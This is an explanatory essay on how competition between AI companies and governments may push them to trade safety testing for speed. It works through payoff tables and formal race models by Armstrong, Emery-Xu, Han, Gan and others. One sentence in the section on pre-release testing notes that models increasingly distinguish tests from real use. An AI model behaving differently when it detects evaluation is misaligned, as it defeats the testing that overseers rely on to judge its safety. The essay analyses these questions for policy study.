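# Speed and Safety in AI Competition: When Rivalry Favours Faster Deployment

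## What the tradeoff is and how rivalry could tilt it

The speed-safety tradeoff in artificial intelligence is the choice between moving faster and having more testing, protection or oversight. AI companies face it in deciding when to release a model, and governments face it in deciding how strictly to regulate those companies. Both have rivals, and researchers in economics and AI policy have asked whether rivalry leads them to choose more speed than they would if they could decide jointly with their rivals.

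In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development everywhere at once, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The head of Anthropic went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must reduce the rate at which their models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But both companies also face financial pressure to keep going. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that they were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which they would have to justify with better and better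 models. People who warn about a technology while racing to build it may be insincere, or each may want everyone to slow down but stand to lose by doing so alone.

### Where speed and safety conflict

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. To train one, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network for weeks or months, then refines the result with narrower data and with rewards for good answers, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer tests the model during the refining and again before release, including whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer then releases the model by either giving customers access through an app or a programming interface, or publishing its trained parameters, called open weights. Once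 the weights are published, anyone can run or change the model, and no one can recall it.

Speed and safety conflict most plainly in pre-release testing, when a developer checks a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before offering it to users. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that careful development takes money and staff, and can also lose a company the advantage of arriving first. Many developers now publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards they will have in place at each level of capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require them by law. Quick checks are less useful than they used to be, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.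 Some developers answer that a laboratory never finds all the faults. They favour iterative deployment, which means releasing early and often and fixing the faults that real use reveals.

Companies also choose how much of their research to publish, and the safer choice is less obvious here. Publishing a training method helps rivals catch up, but publishing a safety method makes their models safer too, which is part of the strategy that Amodei (2026) sets out for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an extreme case in which every lab publishes every capability finding immediately, so no lab can gain a lead by hurrying. Gan treats this case as an ideal because real publication is late and incomplete, and it also reaches foreign competitors.

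Governments face a choice between strict rules at home and keeping up with countries that may not have them. AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so Askell and colleagues expect that one country's rules might lead governments to compete for the companies' favour instead of making development safer. They also cite research in which such competition, as well as international cooperation, raised standards. Mills quotes President Trump's position, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which leaves little room for worry about going too fast.

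### Three claims that need separate evidence

Writers on AI risk tend to combine several claims without distinguishing them. A typical sentence comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025): "Race dynamics create pressure to deploy systems before adequate safety testing." It combines the claims that speed reduces safety, that competition makes developers choose more speed, and, in the word "adequate", that the resulting speed is too high for society. Any of these could be true while another is false.

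Whether speed reduces safety depends on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one with unknown properties. Slower development gives safety research more time before each step up in capability, but it also keeps the world at each level for longer. In Gan's model, slowing down would add risk if all the danger came from models in use, at a constant rate, and progress in safety research depended only on the passage of time, because the dangerous period would last longer. The usefulness of delay also depends on what people do with it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the failures they now worry about, but that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk today.

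Competition makes developers go faster only if arriving early is worth something. Askell and colleagues assume that the first to arrive gains at least a moderate advantage, though they concede that latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and sometimes do better. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare are more doubtful. They argue that the AI race has no finish line, that knowledge spreads quickly to competitors, and that AI products have few network effects, which keep customers with an early leader by making a product more useful as more people use it. Competition might even improve safety. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

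Whether the speed is too high for society is a separate question, because it also depends on the gains and losses of people outside the race. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, in which every firm would be happier if they all stopped, but customers are mostly glad they don't. An industry can therefore serve the public well while moving faster than its members would like, or move at the pace they prefer and still be far too fast for everyone else.

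### Two labs and a market worth 100

The bias toward speed is the gap between how fast rivals go when each decides alone and how fast they would go under a common rule, meaning a limit or requirement that binds every competitor.

Two labs compete for a market worth 100. If both test their models, or if neither does, they split it equally. If only one tests, the other reaches the market sooner and takes 70, leaving 30. Each skipped test also adds an expected accident loss of 10 to both labs, because an accident at one company can turn the public and regulators against all of them. One of the specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected developers to want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident for that reason. A danger that one developer creates for all developers and everyone else is a shared hazard.

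Subtracting the accident losses from the market shares gives these results, with Lab A's written before Lab B's:

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| Lab A skips | 60, 20 | 30, 30 |

If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 50 by testing and 60 by skipping its test. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 20 by testing and 30 by skipping. Skipping is therefore better by 10 whatever Lab A expects Lab B to do, and Lab B faces the same payoffs. Both labs skip and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by testing. The bias toward speed is the difference between the number of tests they skip when deciding alone (two) and the number they would skip when deciding together (none).

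This arrangement is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that label to the real companies. A lab that skips safety work takes 20 of market from its rival but bears only half of the accident loss, which totals 20 across the two labs. The dilemma can arise even if neither lab is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

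With a penalty of 12 for each skipped test, a lab gets 48 from skipping and 50 from testing if its rival tests, and 18 from skipping and 20 from testing if its rival skips. Both labs therefore test, neither incurs the penalty, and each is 20 better off than before. Any penalty above 10 has this effect, so both labs ought to welcome one. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita draws a similar lesson from a formal model of the AI race. He argues that a company may ask for industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because they relieve it of the pressure to match its rivals. Critics suspect that established firms want rules that keep newcomers out, and a company's call for regulation is consistent with either motive.

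The table also includes only the labs' payoffs. Suppose each skipped test brings customers a useful model some months sooner, which they value at 25. The two labs together lose 20 per skipped test, so society gains 5 even though both labs end up worse off. Now suppose instead that customers gain nothing and accidents do 30 worth of harm to bystanders per skipped test. Society then loses 50, more than twice the labs' own loss. The labs behave identically in both cases, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether they are racing too fast for the public.

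Real companies have more than two options. Askell and colleagues, who analyse a table of the same form, note that a company can vary how much it invests in safety, can underinvest unintentionally, and can leave others unsure whether it has kept an agreement.

### What can change the result

The prize for being first affects the tradeoff most directly. If a lab that skipped testing won 55 of the market instead of 70, it would end up with 45, less than the 50 it gets by testing, and the dilemma would disappear. The break-even split is 60 to 40.

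The outcome also depends on who bears the harm. If the lab that skipped testing had to cover the whole loss of 20, for instance through liability, skipping and testing would be equally good for it, and any further charge for harm to outsiders would make testing the better choice. If the public bore all the harm, both labs would still skip and each would keep 50, so they would have no reason to want a common rule, however dangerous their models were.

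Whether a lab can see what its rival does makes no difference in a single round, because skipping leaves it better off either way. It matters once the labs release one model after another, because a lab that catches its rival skipping can start skipping too. If it catches the rival after one release, the rival gains 10 once and then loses 20 on every later release. If it takes three releases, the rival gains 30 before the losses begin. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same tendency in a far more general model of two AI firms. In that model, mutual restraint can last when the danger is high enough, but it is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built.

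Each lab could promise to test, but breaking the promise is worth 10, so without enforcement neither has much reason to believe the other. This is why the companies want neutral, government-backed rules under which someone can verify that a slowdown is happening, as Fortune (2026) reported. They may not be free to arrange a slowdown among themselves. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors not to compete, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might block a coordinated pause.

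Depending on these conditions, rivalry can lead companies to lower their standards for fear of losing ground to rivals with lower ones (a race to the bottom), or to raise them because customers, staff or regulators reward higher ones (a race to the top). Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over, and says those companies then became much more interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has a stake in this account, though he also grants that the commercial race to the bottom "is very real".

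### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that, under stated assumptions about prizes, dangers and information, a bias toward speed could arise, and which change would remove it. Establishing how large the bias is in the actual industry requires measured inputs, and Gan describes the numbers in that model as a scenario, not as estimates.

Experiments observe how real people behave instead of assuming it. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) responded to their opponent's previous move and chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind. This is good evidence that rivalry itself changes how people treat a risk, but weaker evidence about how a company with a board, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake would act.

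Other industries and sciences provide evidence from real accidents and real financial stakes, often over decades, so researchers can compare safety before and after competition increased. The results are hard to apply to AI, where the hazards differ and the rules are newer. For example, Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies do not race to the bottom because regulation, liability and customers already penalize them for unsafe products.

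AI companies' records show how long they tested, what they published, and which pledges they kept or weakened, and laws, vetoes and official statements provide similar evidence about governments. This evidence can show that companies and governments moved faster as rivals drew closer, but it seldom shows what they would have done without a rival, and "we have to keep up" is a convenient justification whatever the motive. Measuring the bias toward speed would require comparison with a joint decision about speed, which the industry has not yet made. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan notes, does not limit how fast they develop.

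## Models of a race to be first

In the previous section, two labs divided a market, and each could only test or skip testing. In the best-known formal model of AI competition, whoever finishes first takes the whole prize, and every team can give up as much safety as it likes to get there. The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which assumed that the first true AI would be extremely powerful, so teams would skimp on precautions if they had to in order to finish first. *AI & Society* published the model in 2016, and researchers have been extending it or disputing its assumptions since.

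### How much safety a leader can afford

Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI. Armstrong and colleagues draw it at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The losers' safety levels don't affect that chance.

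A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake by going just below 0.4. That gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) for staying behind, so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the follower has to go just below 0.2 to win. Staying behind is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the follower gains nothing by overtaking, and the leader wins.

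If the leader has a lead of Δ and a safety level of s, and enmity is e, overtaking is worth s − Δ to the follower and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower does better by overtaking only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. A lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

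The more capable team wins in all these cases, as it would have if both teams had been completely safe, so neither team gains anything from the risk. Two teams deciding together would choose full safety and finish in the same order, so all of the danger in this model comes from bias toward speed. This conclusion follows partly from the choice to give value only to being the one who builds AI, and none to having it sooner. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether the public would accept some danger in exchange for earlier benefits.

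### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which route led there. All n teams then choose the same safety level. Cutting it by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

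If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1). Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also tended to take more risks when they were losing. If all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, as in the two-team example.

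The maximum capability µ also matters, because it determines how much recklessness can achieve. A team gains at most one point by abandoning safety completely. When µ is 4, differences in skill are usually larger than that. When µ is 0.5, a reckless team can overtake any rival that insists on full safety. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
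|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. The authors call this an information hazard, meaning that the knowledge itself does harm. Whether it's safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the parameters. When skill matters a lot, knowing everyone's is more dangerous, because one close runner-up is enough to make the winner cut corners. When teams know only their own capability, the winner cuts corners only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. But in the third row, where enmity and µ are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability.

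Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. The exception is in the last two rows: when teams know only their own capability, going from two to five lowers the chance slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five is less likely to be a weak team with a reason to gamble. When teams can see each other's capabilities, going from two to five more than doubles the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues would rather see groups merge. They do not recommend splitting up AI projects on the basis of the exception, since the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other.

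Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the industry splits into more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so the same total resources produce a faster and more dangerous race. Limiting firms' resources therefore isn't always wise. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work, giving firms more resources can make them safer when there are only a few.

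### When the best team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference between the two states in capability minus safety. They call m the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's probability of winning approaches 1, as in the older model.

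When luck plays a larger part in who wins, cutting corners on safety is less tempting because it improves the odds only slightly. We would therefore expect states to be more careful while a science is young and unpredictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It spent enormous sums and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. The example fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in the meantime, which would have made it hurry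 anyway.

Adding luck also changes the result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are close and cut safety drastically. Which effect is larger depends on m. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and µ at 1.44, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about publicity therefore holds for bitter rivals in a race where small leads are decisive, but elsewhere publicity can make the race safer. Their other finding still holds with luck added, that states that don't know even their own capability are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

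The historical cases for the information result are less convincing. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so openness about the real numbers might have prevented the rush. In the opposite case, the Soviet Union showed its abilities publicly by launching the satellite Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases are evidence that states sped up because of what they believed about a rival, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone gave up safety to do it, which is what the model is about.

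In this model, whether AI developers should have to disclose how capable their systems are depends on m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to measure. They expect m to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier AI may fit that description if more computing power and familiar methods reliably produce better AI models, and disclosure could then make the race more dangerous.

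A lab might also learn that a rival has stopped, which is different from learning how strong the rival is. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and the danger of disaster rises as they go. Eventually they reach a level at which a firm would rather stop than go further, provided its rival stops too. If each can immediately see what the other does, one can stop there knowing that the other will follow. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes. This advantage of openness doesn't appear in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because each team chooses its level of safety only once and so can't respond to a rival's restraint.

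More openness can also make an agreement harder to reach. When firms only partly trust each other to be rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first, preventing an agreement that would have worked with slower detection. The agreement becomes possible again once detection is fast enough.

### Short races, long races and useful risk

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model speed as a separate parameter. Developers must complete a fixed number of steps, earning a small income at each one and competing for a large prize at the end. A safe developer pays a cost at every step and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves faster, for example at 1.5, but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It also loses a step's income if a regulator catches it at that step.

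Developers can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move. The model calculates which strategies spread in a population of 100 developers who tend to imitate whoever is doing better, rather than working out the best reply to each other. This is evolutionary game theory, which biologists use to study competition between inherited behaviours.

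In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose the prize is worth 100 per unit of time to a safe winner. Two safe developers share it and get 50 each. Two unsafe developers finish in two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 per unit of time to them, or 75 each if nothing goes wrong. With a probability p of a setback, each expects 75 × (1 − p), which is more than 50 whenever p is below 33%.

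Safe development spreads through the population only if it earns more than unsafe development. Suppose a developer meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often. If it is safe, it collects 50 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 50 from the two races. If it is unsafe, it takes the whole 150 against a safe rival and 75 against an unsafe one, which comes to 225 × (1 − p) after allowing for the risk p. Safety therefore earns more only if p is above 78%.

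In Han and colleagues' model, developers choose to be safe of their own accord when the risk of disaster from unsafe development is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would be better off if all of them were safe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and want regulation there. Below 33% is the innovation zone, where developers take risks and gain from it on average, so penalising unsafe behaviour would slow useful progress.

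A one-in-three chance of disaster is an alarming risk to leave unregulated. "Useful" here depends on measuring social welfare as the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out harm to anyone else. If each setback harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer, the boundary of the innovation zone drops from 33% to 17%. If outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer, it drops to about 3%. The argument for tolerating risk is reasonable for a faulty product that a company can withdraw at its own expense, but very weak for an accident that could kill people.

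Han and colleagues also modelled a case in which an unsafe developer's setback harms its safe rival. This makes almost no difference in a short race, because the safe developer has already lost the prize and has little else at stake. Adding competitors has a large effect: with five teams, the dilemma zone runs from 33% to 94%, because one unsafe team can take the prize from the other four.

In a long race, the prize is so distant that income from each step matters more, and safe and conditional developers usually prevail. The authors find that these developers can be too cautious, which lowers their own earnings. With no monitoring, an income of 4 per step and a safety cost of 1, everyone would earn more by being unsafe if p were below 50%, but conditional developers can compete with unsafe ones whenever p is above 25%. The authors conclude that policymakers should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

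This result is less robust than the one for short races. Conditional developers who meet an unsafe rival copy it and are unsafe for nearly the whole race, but in the 2019 version's payoff table they never suffer a setback. If they faced the same risk as the rival, their threshold would rise from 25% to 50% and the excess caution in this example would disappear. Excess caution could still arise under a strict regulator, who can make unsafe play unprofitable even when the risk is small.

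### Changing the assumptions

These models all assume a race for a single prize, whereas real AI companies earn money continuously and so have something to lose. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint can last because both firms keep earning profits until a disaster ends those profits for both. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), finds that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experience. The published version of Han and colleagues' *To Regulate or Not* (2020) calls its race "idealised" and notes that believing in a race can have the consequences of one even if no race exists.

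Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. This is a strange assumption for a danger that might include human extinction, and it affects the result. If a disaster is worth −h instead of 0, the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of Δ(1 + h)/e. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2, an enmity (e) of 0.5 and a disaster worth −1, the leader's safety doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

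*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. In between, in some cases each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

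Fear of disaster may restrain competitors less when there are many of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in UChicago Harris's account, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Stopping can remove a good part of the danger when the competitor is one of two states, but very little when it is one firm among many.

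In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This is implausible for AI, because every developer trains and tests powerful models along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, which makes the race more dangerous because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as in the earlier model, unless its incentive to cut corners is weak enough that it still chooses the maximum. The laggard may be the more dangerous state. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a very hostile and capable one may take the risk while still behind. The calibrated models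 of 2026, such as Gan's, go further and expose every lab to the same hazard throughout the race.

The assumption that more safety always means less speed may matter most for policy. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down, because the same work also makes the product better. Nobody then gains by going below 0.3, so a leader who is 0.2 ahead can choose 0.5 without falling behind, even when enmity is 1, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50%. Rinehart claims that the pressure to release models has improved alignment tools, which in this model would mean that a large part of safety doesn't slow teams down. Unsafe work can also be slow, because, as Han and colleagues note, the loss of public trust might delay everyone if developers are caught taking risks. But states may respond to a less dangerous technology by deploying it with less care, which would offset part of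 the improvement in safety.

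## Models in which every lab shares the danger

If an AI catastrophe at one lab would also ruin every other lab, each lab has a selfish reason to be careful. Several economists asked in 2026 whether that reason is strong enough to stop a race, and all concluded that it often isn't. Gan's model, the most detailed, quantifies how much faster three labs go when each chooses its own speed than under a common rule.

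### What a month of delay is worth

Gan follows the labs through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, each lab uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% for research that makes its models more capable and 5% for safety research, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Models help with the research that improves them, so the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. Three quarters of the danger falls in that second half.

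A lab can slow down by doing less capability research, but only a large cut makes much difference. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, and each lab's total compute doubles every six months regardless. A lab that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its compute takes 22 months instead of 18.

Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. It builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe might occur:

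hazard = (danger of models in use + danger of training stronger ones) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. But a slower lab also spends more months with dangerous models in use.

Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, meaning how much the total hazard over the takeoff period falls if development takes one month longer. The total at full speed is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.39)). The knowledge from one more month removes about 0.108 of this and the extra exposure adds back about 0.026, for a net reduction of 0.083, or 8.3%, calculated from unrounded figures. If all the labs took that extra month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

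All of this depends on safety researchers learning something useful. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and the labs in this model would not slow down even if they decided together.

### Why each lab refuses the extra month

Every lab has a business to lose, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. Arriving early makes a lab more likely to win. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

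Suppose the labs could agree to take one more month. None of them would lose ground to the others, but their income would arrive a month later. Gan assumes they discount the future at 3% a year, so the delay would reduce the value of that income by 0.25%. They should therefore accept any month that lowers the hazard by more than 0.25%, and a month that lowers it by 8.3% far exceeds that threshold.

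A lab that slows down alone loses the same 0.25%, plus another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. It also gains less safety, because only its own models become less dangerous, and they account for a third of the industry's hazard. A month's delay is worth 8.3% when every lab takes it, but only about 2.75% when one lab does. This only matches what the lab loses, so it has no reason to slow down.

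A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if a month's delay by every lab would lower the hazard by at least about 8.3%. This threshold is 33 times the one the labs would use if they decided together. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of it. Another 0.5 points arise because the lab ignores harm to its two rivals' businesses, which its delay also helps protect, since it gains nothing by protecting them. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

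Gan then removes these causes one at a time and works out how fast the labs would go:

| | Capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest remains, but labs count the harm to each other | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Labs ignore the harm to each other, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
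| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research does not quite halt at a 0.06% share of compute, because compute keeps doubling. By month 69, that share is more than three times as much compute as 50% was at the start.

The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the uncounted harm first lowers the risk to 33%, and then removing the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. Neither order is correct, because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that gets only a third of the benefit of a delay needs three times as much benefit to make up for any loss, so a 2.5% loss in the contest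 becomes 7.5% of the hurdle.

### Which numbers are assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that come from judgments in a worked example, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, then works backwards to find the strength of contest that would make racing labs choose it. We can therefore use the model only to work out what would have to be true if labs raced this fast, not as evidence that they do. Discounting and uncounted harm justify a hurdle of only 0.75%, so the rest of the hurdle has to come from the contest.

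This requires a much stronger contest when the assumed danger is higher. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, a year's head start has to multiply a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5. If the chance is 25%, a racing lab's hurdle falls to 1.7%, and by the same formula a year's head start has to multiply the odds by only about 1.12. Evidence on how long an early release keeps its customers could help show which of these very different markets is more realistic, and would test the model better than another round of fitting.

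At the 25% setting, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. The contest explains 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, an average of 44%, so uncounted harm is the larger cause on average.

The model no longer fits when the risk is below about 11.8%, because discounting and uncounted harm are then enough to push labs past 50% research without any competition. This limit is a problem because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan points out that the model needs the risk of a full-speed takeoff in particular, which should be higher than a general estimate. That is probably true, but the surveys don't measure how much higher it is.

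The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so shortening the period by a month avoids more of it. With a 9-month takeoff period, no contest strength makes 50% the best choice for a lab whose rivals chose 50%, because it would do better by almost stopping or by racing at full speed. Labs can still race in a short takeoff. At Gan's original contest strength, they put 95% of their compute into capability research and finish in 7 months. The fit fails in two other cases where delay is less valuable: when models in use cause more than about 79% of the danger, and when a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%, instead of the 40% that Gan assumes.

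A more basic weakness is that customers bring in no money in the model. Labs that put 95% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety have none left to serve customers, and a real company with data centres to pay for could not do that for long. The missing revenue also means that a lab free to choose would move compute from serving customers into safety research, so Gan has to fix the safety share at 5% to prevent this.

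The common rule is also best only for the labs. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting 51 extra months and what a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so 69 months is not an estimate of the right timing for society.

### More labs, or one careful lab

In Gan's model, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. With two labs, the labs put 11% of their compute into capability research and the risk is 53%. With four, they put in 95% and the risk is 81%. Each new lab gives the others another rival to take the prize from and shrinks the share of the industry's hazard that any one lab controls. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given speed. If each new lab instead brings its own hazard, labs may do less capability research, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

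In Gan's model, a new lab brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the same danger when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms. Suppose, for illustration, that one firm with 100 units would put 40 into speed and 60 into safety. If those units were split evenly between two firms and each put 30 into speed, the industry would put 60 into speed and 40 into safety.

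In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but can make its arrival safer or more dangerous. The effect on safety reverses at the critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. A government project that put safety first might also help by making private firms more cautious.

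The two models differ on how much one careful lab can achieve. UChicago Harris reports that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan's results are much less encouraging. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

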